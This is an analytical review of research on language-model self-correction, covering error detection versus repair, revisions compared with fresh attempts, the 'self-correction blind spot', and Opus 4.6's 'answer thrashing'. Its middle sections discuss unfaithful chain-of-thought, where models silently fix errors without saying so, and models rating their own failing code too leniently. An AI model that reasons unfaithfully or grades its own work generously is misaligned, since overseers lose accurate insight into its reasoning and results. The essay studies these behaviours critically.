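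Accuracy can rise even when most revisions are wrong. In debates on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84 percent of the answers GPT-4.1 changed ended up wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7 to 45.2 percent. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues argue that extra rounds or agents can't raise expected accuracy while most revisions are wrong, but this is true only if revisions make at least as many right answers wrong as they make wrong answers right.

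Even genuine miscorrections may be weak evidence about how well a model revises, because the questions it first gets wrong tend to be hard for it. If the model in the earlier example, for which half the questions were easy and half hard, started over on the questions it first got wrong, it would miss 82 percent of them again. That is well within the range that Nilayam and colleagues report. They did not compare revisions with fresh attempts at the same questions, so their results can't show that a model is worse at revising an answer than at starting over.

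Differences in how often models change their answers are more informative. On difficult math problems, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash initially scored 76 and 79 percent. GPT-4.1 then changed its answers about seven times as often as Gemini in debate, and the gap was similar in self-correction. A tester who counts only corrected answers could mistake Gemini's infrequent revisions for an inability to repair errors.

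### Explaining an error after seeing the answer

A detailed explanation of a mistake can misleadingly suggest that the model found it, as Lee (2026) shows in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Lee gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked each model to explain its choices.

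With no information about the texts' source, DeepSeek V4 matched only 23 percent of them correctly, below the 33 percent expected from guessing, yet its average stated confidence was 88 percent. Its explanations were also the most self-critical, with 68 of 114 using "stereotype" or a related word, often about its own reasoning. Claude Fable 5, which matched 94 percent correctly, used such words in 18 of 96 explanations.

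The study shows that a model can write a convincing diagnosis of a kind of error it often makes. It does not show that DeepSeek V4 failed to learn from its explanations, and Lee makes no claim about learning. Each session was a separate conversation, so an explanation in one could not affect the answers in another. The model also did not have to find its errors, because the correct matches were already in front of it. The study used only three texts, so its accuracy figures may not hold for other writing. Lee suggests asking for the matches again in the same session, but the model could then copy the ones it had been shown, so new texts would make a fairer test.

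### When finding fails and when repair fails

Samanta and colleagues measured how well eight open models found and repaired errors in their own solutions to math, science and common-sense questions. When a model judged its answer wrong, it had to name the first bad step, and the software restarted the solution from just before that step. At the first check, the models flagged 55 percent of their wrong answers and accepted 89 percent of their right ones. After up to ten rounds, 10.8 percent of the initially wrong answers had been corrected.

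The models revised only the answers they had flagged as wrong. Out of every 100 wrong answers, they missed 45, flagged but failed to fix 44, and fixed 11. The balance between missed errors and failed repairs differed greatly between models. Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 15 percent of its wrong answers, so it rarely attempted a repair. GPT-OSS-120B flagged 88 percent, so repair was its larger problem. When the prompt for the next attempt included GPT-OSS-120B's own account of the error, its overall gain doubled from 11 to 22 points.

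In some failed repairs, the model had located the error in the wrong place. In a separate test, Samanta and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong and compared the steps they named with those chosen by three Claude models. Restarts from before the first error were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as those that left it in place. Part of this difference may arise because errors are easier to locate in easier problems. GPT-OSS-120B named a step after the first error in 8 percent of the cases compared, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 66 percent.

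How hard an error is to find also depends on its kind. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models had the most trouble detecting omissions, probably because a missing premise leaves no false statement to point to. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) found that in visual puzzles, models often blamed a conspicuous contradiction near the end and overlooked the small omission that had caused it. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models also tended to place the error too late when a solution misread the question. Knowing the right answer doesn't help detect faulty reasoning that happens to reach it, as happened in 24 of the 237 solutions that *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined.

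Repair can fail even when the model knows exactly where the error is. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, gave models 200 questions about images, each with a chain of reasoning into which GPT-5 had inserted one error. Unlike PaLM 2 in the restart experiment, the models could see the faulty step while they answered. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered correctly:

| | Faulty reasoning shown | Wrong step also named | Type of error named instead |
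|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro Preview** | 82.5 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 80.5 | 82.0 | 89.5 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 74.0 | 75.5 | 76.5 |

Naming the step that contained the error helped each model answer only three more questions correctly out of 200. Naming the type of error, such as a misread image or a misapplied formula, helped the two stronger models answer 16 and 18 more. The errors were not the models' own, and the type alone may have ruled out some wrong answers. Still, GPT-5.2 could evidently answer many of these questions once it was told what had gone wrong, which the location alone did not show. Llama 4 Maverick gained little from either hint, so it more likely failed because it could not answer the questions in the first place.

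## Checking whether a correction came from finding the error

Models also fix answers they have just approved. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, then showed each model its own wrong answers, with separate prompts to detect and correct errors. A variant of the correction prompt named the step where the error was supposed to be, and another procedure repeated the checking and solving for up to three rounds.

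| | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a location hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-Chat** | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 6 (20%) |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 114 (68%) |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) | 90 (61%) |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 15 errors but fixed 43, so at least 28 of its fixes were to answers it had called correct. Those 28 are 21 percent of the errors it didn't flag. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 errors and fixed only 45, so at least 92 flagged errors stayed wrong.

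### Problems with the totals

Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent abilities. The totals aren't enough to show this, because Li does not report which of the flagged errors each model fixed. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 errors and left 31 unflagged, so it could have flagged anywhere from 14 to all 45 of the errors it fixed. If flagging an error made no difference to whether the model fixed it, that number would be about 37.

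*RITE* (2026) links noticing and fixing within each run, for shopping agents whose tools sometimes return a wrong value without warning. The last value an agent obtained from the tool was right in 23.3 percent of runs where it had noticed the problem, and in 0.3 percent of runs where it had not. An agent has to query the tool again to get the right value, and it has little reason to do so if it has noticed nothing. In a math problem, by contrast, a model can reach the right answer without noticing its error, just by working through the problem again.

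Li's verdict prompt also gave the models less chance to find an error than the correction prompt did. It asked for the verdict before the explanation, while the correction prompt told the models to check each step carefully. Haiku may have found some errors during correction that it had missed when giving its verdict.

Another limitation is that Li tested only wrong answers. GPT-3.5's detection rate of 82 percent could come from a tendency to call most answers wrong, and the process that fixed wrong answers could also spoil right ones. On the materials science questions in *MatSciBench* (2025), self-correction by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342.

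Li's abstract says that location hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek fixed 8 errors with hints and 5 without. With only 30 errors, that rise could be chance. GPT-3.5 and Haiku fixed far fewer errors with hints. Each hint was the model's own guess at where the error was, and Li did not measure how often these guesses were right. A wrong hint directs the model to a correct step, which may be why these results differ from the gains Tyen and colleagues got from true locations.

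Telling a model the true location of an error doesn't always help much either. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted tool-using agents just after an error in a task. In one of three test environments, telling the agent which action was wrong changed almost nothing, while instructions for repairing the damage raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs.

### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

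DeepSeek answered 94 percent of the problems correctly but fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and explains it with the error depth hypothesis: stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. Deep errors are misreadings of the problem or flaws in logic, as opposed to shallow slips in calculation.

The paradox may not exist, because the 95 percent confidence interval for DeepSeek's fix rate runs from 6 to 35 percent, which includes the rates of both other models. Three more fixes would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5.

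The evidence on error types is also weak. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 percent of DeepSeek's, as the hypothesis predicts. But 63 percent of Haiku's errors were deep ones, and Haiku fixed a larger share of its errors than any other model. The models classified their own errors, and these labels are doubtful when a model accepts 90 percent of its wrong answers as correct.

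If stronger models do fix a smaller share of their errors, this may be because the few problems they get wrong are the hardest for them. The error depth hypothesis needs evidence that deep errors resist revision more than calculation errors do on equally difficult questions. Testing this would require people to label the errors by type and then compare the fix rates for each type within one model.

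### Comparing a revision with a fresh attempt

Li suggests that some models correct errors by accident, by solving the problem again. The three-round results for Haiku and GPT-3.5 fit this explanation. If each remaining wrong answer had the same chance of being fixed in every round as in the single revision, three rounds would fix 64 percent of Haiku's errors and 61 percent of GPT-3.5's. The models actually fixed 61 and 68 percent. DeepSeek would have fixed 42 percent but fixed only 20, so it probably kept failing on the same problems. These figures don't prove that the models were re-solving, since a model that found a new share of its errors in each round could produce the same results.

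Sometimes a model has little choice but to start over. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined failed solutions by a model that was right 27.8 percent of the time. Only 32.9 percent of the failed solutions contained a false equation that could be located, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step, so only 16 percent of all the failures had correct steps before a false equation. This may understate how many solutions had steps worth keeping, because a solution can also go wrong halfway through by misreading the question, without containing a false equation. A retry that included a diagnosis of the error fixed 18.5 percent of 1,068 failures, compared with 15.1 percent for a retry without one.

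To find out how much re-solving contributes, a tester can have the model answer the same questions again without its first answer in view:

1. Ask every question once and keep all the answers, right and wrong.
2. Ask for a verdict on each answer in a separate conversation.
3. Ask for a revision, with the first answer in the prompt.
4. Ask the original question again, without the first answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, and compare how often each fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones. Do this separately for flagged and unflagged answers.

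Li ran the models at temperature zero, where step 4 would usually reproduce the first answer. The tester therefore needs a higher temperature in steps 3 and 4. The comparison must also use fresh attempts at the questions the model first got wrong, because the model's overall accuracy includes easier questions.

If revision fixes 29 percent of Haiku's errors and fresh attempts also fix 29 percent, seeing the first answer didn't raise the fix rate. If fresh attempts fix only 10 percent, seeing the first answer helped, but perhaps only by supplying correct early steps. The best evidence that finding errors matters would be that revision fixes more errors than fresh attempts do when Haiku flagged the answer as wrong, but not when it didn't.

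Such a test also needs many failures. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) had 85 failed attempts by its stronger model to fix Python bugs. Retries that included a record of the failed attempt did 10.6 percentage points better than plain retries, but the margin of error was about 19 points either way.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared revisions with fresh attempts on whole question sets, ten times for each model. In one task, the model had to match an answer to a math question with the reasoning behind it, choosing from four options. In another, it answered questions about the order of events. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

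| | Math reasoning: fresh attempt | Revision | Order of events: fresh attempt | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Large** | 73.8 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 76.7 | 76.2 | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 82.9 | 80.9 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| **GPT-4o** | 79.4 | 79.2 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 95.7 | 95.4 | 54.0 | 53.6 |

Only Claude's two differences were statistically significant, one a loss and the other a gain. The paper's text says no model gained significantly from revision, but Claude did on the order of events. In the other comparisons, revising was about as good as starting over. These are totals, so revisions and fresh attempts could still have fixed different questions.

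Tao and colleagues also found that models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on the math task, which they take as a sign that the models detect errors. But models could produce the same pattern just by solving each problem again. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets about 85 right and 15 wrong. If it then answers every question again without checking its first answers, guessing again where it doesn't know, it changes about 75 percent of its wrong answers but only about 4 percent of its right ones, a ratio of 17 to 1.

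Including the first answer in the prompt can even make a second attempt worse. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small coding models up to eight more attempts whenever a program failed its tests. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9 percent of the tasks when each retry was a fresh attempt. It solved 68.8 percent when the prompt included its failed program, and adding the test results did not improve that figure. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With the failed program in the prompt, the three Qwen models wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent in fresh attempts. The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher when it retried with the failed program and test results than when it did not retry, and without the fresh attempts for comparison, that gain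 would have seemed to come from the test results.

Revision can beat a fresh attempt when the model receives new information. In *DecompGym* (2026), where models design algorithms, one retry after feedback from a judge solved 94 of 119 failed cases, while one fresh attempt solved 67. The judge's feedback often named the defect, so the model did not have to find it.

### Silent repair in written reasoning

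A model can reach the right result without fixing its original error. In one of Dokme and colleagues' environments, the agent left the error in place in 40 of its 84 successful runs. In some cases, the error was a duplicate payment. Something similar happens in chains of thought, where a model can make a mistake in its written reasoning and correct it without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls this "silent error correction".

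*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies how models recover from inserted errors. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model changed a number, operation or phrase, and the first model continued from the altered text. On GSM8K, inserting an error lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 96.4 to 89.3 percent, Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.4 to 43.1 percent, and that of Command R7B, a small model, from 88.0 to 10.8 percent.

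Some recoveries were explicit. After an inserted sentence gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, Llama's output noted that the problem gave 1.2 and recalculated. Other recoveries were silent, as in a problem where ice cream came in cartons of 15 servings but the altered text gave 20. Nemo 12B divided 60 servings by 15 and reached the right answer without mentioning the 20. It may not have detected the error, since it could have copied the 15 from the question. Silver and colleagues did not count the silent recoveries.

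Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, did count them. They took correct solutions, increased one calculated number by 1 or by 101, deleted the rest and had the model continue. People then read each continuation. They labeled a recovery unfaithful if the text showed no clear basis for the return to the right value. The results for GSM8K, as percentages of all continuations, were:

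| | Increased by 1: all recoveries | Unfaithful recoveries | Increased by 101: all recoveries | Unfaithful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 79.0 | 28.4 | 97.8 | 16.7 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 67.7 | 65.0 | 89.7 | 87.9 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 31.7 | 29.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 |

The unfaithful column undercounts silent repairs. The main text says that a faithful recovery explicitly identifies the error, but the annotators also counted a recovery as faithful if the model, without comment, redid the calculation or wrote the correct value straight after the error.

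A model can also correct an error but keep a wrong value calculated from it. In one example, Samantha has $125 and Daisy has $50 more, but the altered text gave them $123 and $173. GPT-4 added up the girls' money using the correct $125 for Samantha and the wrong $173 for Daisy. If it had recognized that $123 was wrong, it would have had good reason to recalculate Daisy's share too.

Yee and colleagues argue that faithful and unfaithful recoveries have distinct mechanisms, because changes to the test affected them differently. They write that each change that raised one lowered the other, but larger errors raised both for Llama. GPT-4 already recovered from close to 100 percent of large errors, so a fall in one kind of recovery had to offset most of any rise in the other. Asking models to notice and fix mistakes changed what they wrote more than how often they recovered. On GSM8K, it raised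 Claude's faithful recoveries from 3.2 to 15.9 percent, but its total recoveries only from 69.5 to 76.8 percent.

### Inserted errors and the model's own

Reasoning models can silently fix an error after their reasoning has ended. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of small open models. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for muffins, and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted error gave 3 + 4 as 6, and the model's reasoning continued to a total of $20. Its final answer then used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total of $18, without mentioning the change.

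Phan and colleagues call this a hidden ability to detect errors, and they tested whether the models had instead memorized the answers or solved the problems again. Memorization can't explain it, because the models also recovered on newly written problems. To test whether the models were solving the problems again, the researchers hid the question and showed them only the faulty reasoning. The table shows how often three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave a correct final answer after reasoning that ended in a wrong one. The last column covers the models' own errors, and I recalculated it as a percentage of the cases where the reasoning was wrong.

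| | Inserted error | Inserted error, question hidden | Model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-8B** | 55 | 41 | 11 |
| **R1-14B** | 77 | 62 | 7 |
| **R1-32B** | 74 | 67 | 9 |

Models still often recovered when the question was hidden, and Phan and colleagues conclude that they were not simply re-solving the problem. But the reasoning still contained the numbers 16, 3 and 4, so a model could add 3 and 4 again without ever judging that 6 was wrong. The model does redo that sum in its final answer.

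The last column is also consistent with the models solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues report a 1.9 percent recovery rate for R1-8B's own errors, but they divide by all questions, including those it reasoned through correctly. Among only the questions where its reasoning was faulty, the rate is 11 percent, still far below the 55 percent for inserted errors. The figures for the two larger models are based on only a handful of recoveries.

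*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes silent corrections as frequent in multi-step math problems. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them in unaltered reasoning and found no evidence of them, except on problems the models had probably seen in training. Tests with inserted errors don't reliably show how often models repair their own errors. A model that reads an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 can usually add 3 and 4 correctly the next time. If the model made the error itself, it has already failed at that step, so it is more likely to fail again.

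## Testing whether a model treats its own text differently from someone else's

A model may fail to fix its own errors because they are hard for it to correct, or because it is less likely to question text that appears as its own. A swap test separates these explanations by keeping the error the same and changing where it appears. The tester writes a wrong answer into the model's own turn and lets the model continue, then puts the same answer in a user's message and lets the model reply.

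In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran this test on 14 open models that don't write long reasoning before they answer. One item contains the question 1 + 1 and the wrong answer 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when the 3 was in its own turn. Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for a model's failure to fix an error in its own text when it fixes the same error in someone else's.

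### Measuring the blind spot

The size of the blind spot is

blind spot rate = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn) / (share corrected in a user's message)

An error counts as corrected if the model reaches the right final answer. On grade-school math, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 97.4 percent of errors in a user's message and 65.5 percent of errors in its own turn. The blind spot rate is one minus the ratio of the second figure to the first, which here is 32.8 percent. A rate of zero means that the model corrects errors equally often in both places, and a negative rate means that it corrects them more often in its own turn.

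Tsui used three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to grade-school problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder problems, with errors that a language model made without being told to. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct, averaged over the 14 models. The last column gives the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn.

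| | Error in user's message | Error in model's own turn | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SCLI5** | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| **GSM8K-SC** | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| **PRM800K-SC** | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The blind spot rate averaged 64.5 percent, but models differed widely. When the error was in their own turn, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the trivial answers and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 percent. Outside math, the rate was also high, averaging 62.8 percent for four of the models on logical deduction and object tracking.

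Most commercial models can't be tested this way because their developers don't let users write the start of the model's reply. Of the two that Tsui could test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average rate of 52.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 had 41.4 percent. Sonnet's largest gap was on the trivial questions, where it corrected 99.7 percent of the errors in a user's message but 42.7 percent of those in its own turn, so it clearly could answer the questions it left wrong.

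### What else changes when the error moves

Moving an error from the model's own turn to a user's message changes more than who seems to have written it. "The answer is 3" is a complete reply, so a model that has it in its own turn is likely to stop there. A model that receives it from a user has to write something new, and it may solve the problem again without checking the 3. Tsui acknowledges that the test cannot separate the effect of who seems to have written the error from the effect of starting a new turn.

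*The Self-Correction Illusion* reduces this problem by asking the model to check its work in every condition. The model's earlier reasoning contains a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96. In the baseline, the model receives only the request to check. In the other conditions, it also receives an exact copy of the claim, presented as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. The score counts only replies that name the claim and reject it.

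GPT-4o rejected the claim in 40 percent of baseline cases and in 90 percent of cases when a user's message repeated it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 53 and 93 percent. *The Self-Correction Illusion* reports significant increases in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with the best presentation in each adding 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 problems.

However, the copy also shows the model which claim to examine, while in the baseline it has to find the claim in its own reasoning. For Qwen2.5-72B, part of the increase in flagging came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, without attributing it to anyone else, and the rest came from presenting it as coming from elsewhere. Neither change made final answers more accurate, because the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

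### Training data and reasoning models

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to fine-tune models after their initial training. These mostly show polished answers, so they rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on". In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example had none. In two datasets of long reasoning written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Part of that difference comes from the length of the examples, and "But" often doesn't introduce a correction.

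Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, over 98 percent of them from outside math, and its blind spot rate fell by 76 percent. On GSM8K-SC, the rate fell from 97 to 35 percent. The share of errors the model corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent, but the share it corrected in a user's message fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, which also lowers the rate. If the share for user messages had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen only to 44 percent. A tester should therefore report both shares along with the rate.

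Reasoning models had small or negative blind spot rates. Qwen3-14B allows a close comparison because it can run with or without long reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, it reached the right answer 11.7 percent of the time without long reasoning and 84.3 percent with it.

The models' reinforcement learning may not be what removes the blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B learned from written reasoning that included corrections, and its blind-spot rate on GSM8K-SC was −3 percent. The 8-billion-parameter version learned from similar material but still had a rate of 49 percent on the trivial questions.

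Evidence on when models start writing "wait" also points to training data. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of math problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 cases the model still almost never wrote the word. By contrast, 13 of 14 models started using it after fine-tuning on written reasoning. These results don't measure the blind spot, and a model can correct an error without writing "wait".

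Tsui also looked for the effect of position in the activations of two small models, using the average difference between activations for errors in the model's own turn and for errors in a user's message. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations along this difference, towards the pattern for a user's message, raised the share of errors it corrected on GSM8K-SC from 1.9 to 25.8 percent. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The model corrected 65.2 percent of errors when they were in a user's message, so the shift reproduced only part of the effect of position.

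### What "Wait" does to right answers

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot rate by 89.3 percent, from 64.5 percent to about 7 percent. This average understates the remaining gap on hard problems because it includes a negative rate on the trivial questions, where models did better with "Wait" than when the error was in a user's message. On PRM800K-SC, the rate calculated from the averages in the table is still about 19 percent.

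"Wait" keeps the model from stopping and suggests that something is wrong. "But" and "However" do both too. On GSM8K-SC, "Wait" raised accuracy from 18.3 to 79.6 percent, "But" to 61.1 percent, and "However" to 60.2 percent. "Wait" seems to work differently from moving the error to a user's message, because it hardly shifted the activations along the direction that Tsui found.

All three datasets contain only wrong answers, so they can't show how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a right one. As with any request to revise, the risk is greatest for accurate models, because they have more right answers that could change. A direct test would add "Wait" after the model's right answers to the same problems and count how many change.

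Related experiments suggest that prompting models to doubt can make them challenge true statements too, but that the doubt is not indiscriminate. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) used "wait" to try to make models challenge users' false statements. This could increase challenges to false statements, but for some models it also increased challenges to true ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged models' answers to multiple-choice questions without giving new information. When the models had room to reason, they corrected wrong answers more than they abandoned right ones in most settings. These models had at most 8 billion parameters.

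Kou and colleagues tested whether models write "wait" more often after errors than after correct steps. They gave each model a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, then checked whether "wait" or a similar word appeared within two sentences. Their measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is how often such a word follows an error, the false-alarm rate is how often one follows correct steps, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If the rates are 60 and 20 percent, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. A model that writes "wait" equally often in both cases scores zero, however often it writes it.

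For OLMo-3, an open model that already used the word "wait", one form of reinforcement learning raised d′ but also made the model more likely to write such words in general. A "wait" that the model writes itself can therefore carry information about errors, but when a tester adds the word after every answer, only what the model writes next can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* also compared user messages that repeated the wrong claim with and without "Wait" before the claim. Adding the word didn't raise rejections any further, and for GPT-4o the increase was 20 points with it, compared with 50 without it. This doesn't contradict Tsui's result, because the word was in the user's message rather than the model's own turn.

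### A spectral account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot. A small disturbance in a model's activations at one step affects its activations at later steps. Petrova and Vejsiu multiply these step-by-step effects together and use the spectral radius of the product, ρ, to measure whether the disturbance grows or fades. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance eventually fades. According to their theorem, a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is 1 or more.

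The theory predicts that ordinary fine-tuning leaves ρ at 1 or above and that reinforcement learning brings it below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu report values of 1.31 for Llama 3 8B and 1.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, with blind spot rates of 64.2 and 61.5 percent. For two reasoning models, they report 0.81 and 0.74, with rates of 9.8 and 7.4 percent. The theory also predicts that a word such as "Wait" will trigger correction if

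κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where κ measures how much the word changes the activations relative to their size.

This condition fails for the models it is meant to explain. When ρ is 1.31, the right-hand side is −0.13, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is empty when ρ is 1 or more. To explain the effect of "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, but their own theorem implies there is no blind spot at that value. In their proof, they also derive that κ must be below the threshold but conclude that it must be above it.

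A more basic problem with the theorem is that its proof represents an error from outside as text in the input and the model's own error as a disturbance in the activations. In the swap test, both errors are text in the input, so this distinction can't explain why the model treats them differently.

The reported measurements don't support the theory either. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot rate of 64.5 percent across four models, the same figure Tsui found across 14 models. But the rates they list for the four models average about 36 percent. The theory therefore adds little to the explanation based on training data.

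### Errors the models really made

Phan and colleagues found that models recover from inserted errors more often than from their own, so these blind spot rates may not apply to a model's real mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, far below the rates for inserted errors.

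Tsui treats these percentages as the minimum share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. But the test includes only errors that the models left uncorrected, so the correction rate in their own turn is zero by definition. Any success on a second attempt therefore counts as evidence of a blind spot. Comparing these results with fresh attempts at the same questions would show how many of the corrections depended on seeing the error.

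Better evidence comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested how models judge their own code. GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. Automated tests then showed which fixes worked. The researchers measured how often GPT-5 rated a working fix above a failing one, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

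GPT-5 scored 0.99 when rating its own fixes in a user's message in a new conversation. It scored 0.92 when the fix was in its own earlier turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The scores fell mainly because GPT-5 rated failing fixes higher. It could identify those fixes as bad in a new conversation, so the drop isn't explained by its errors being hard to detect.

The layout of the conversation doesn't explain it either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes presented as its own earlier turn, it scored 0.99. Khullar and colleagues therefore warn that tests using other models' output can make a model look better at checking its own work than it is. Sonnet's score seems to conflict with the swap test, where placing someone else's error in the model's turn was enough to reduce corrections. However, the swap test depends on the model correcting an error without being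 asked, while Sonnet was asked for a rating.

In a related test on insecure code, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on how leniently it judged its own code. A reasoning model may therefore have no blind spot on math problems and still judge its own code too generously. Testers can guard against this by asking for the verdict in a new conversation, with the answer in the user's message.

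### Leniency toward a model's own work

Models may also be worse at finding errors in their own work than in others' work, even when both appear in the same format. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had six models reason step by step about audio clips, then asked each model to find the wrong steps in its own reasoning and in the other models' reasoning. Four of the six did worse on their own. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, which were the best critics among the open models. Gemma 3 also detects errors better in answers it did not write.

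Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that makes a mistake is likely to accept the same mistake when checking. But this comparison, unlike the swap test, uses different texts. Stronger models may make errors that are harder for any critic to spot, which would also explain why the best critics had the largest gaps. *Verification Mirage* adjusted for how convincing each model's errors were and still found that models were more lenient toward their own, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

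A model's apparent preference for its own work can also disappear under closer analysis. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose story elements from a fixed list, then rate their own and one another's choices. Seven rated their own choices higher on average than those of others. After accounting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges whose ratings barely varied, the researchers found no overall preference for the models' own choices.

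Story choices labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labeled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. In contrast, Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who had written insecure code usually changed its average risk rating by less than half a point out of ten. Labels may matter more for story choices because those have no correct answer.

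The "own" label doesn't always raise ratings. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised ratings for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

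## When a model calls its answer wrong and writes it again

In rare cases, a model rejects its answer, works out the right one, and then writes the rejected answer again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, calls this answer thrashing. Anthropic found the behavior while reviewing text the model had written during training. It differs from the errors a model leaves in place because it judges its own work too generously and approves of them.

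### One triangle, two areas

In the published example, Opus 4.6 had to find the area S of a triangle. It derived the equation −(1/2)S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model wrote 48 and put a check mark beside it. It then questioned the result, multiplied −12 by −2, got 24 and wrote "Yes, S = 24." Immediately afterwards, it gave its final answer as 48 cm².

The model repeated this loop several more times in its reasoning. It wrote that it kept writing 48 "by accident", wrote in capital letters that the answer was 24, and then wrote 48 again. Later it blamed a demon and wrote that it would type 48 in its response. Its response to the user explained that multiplying by −2 gives S = 24, then gave the area as 48 cm² in the next sentence.

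In most of the failed corrections described so far, the model may have lacked something it needed, such as the location of the error or a better answer. Opus 4.6 had both, since it detected the error, redid the multiplication that had gone wrong, and produced the right value. Those steps cover all three abilities that Li distinguishes. The model failed afterwards, when it generated the tokens that state the answer.

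Opus 4.6 challenged the error in its own text, so the self-correction blind spot doesn't describe this case either. It wrote "NO" without the added "Wait" that the models Tsui tested often needed, but still returned to 48.

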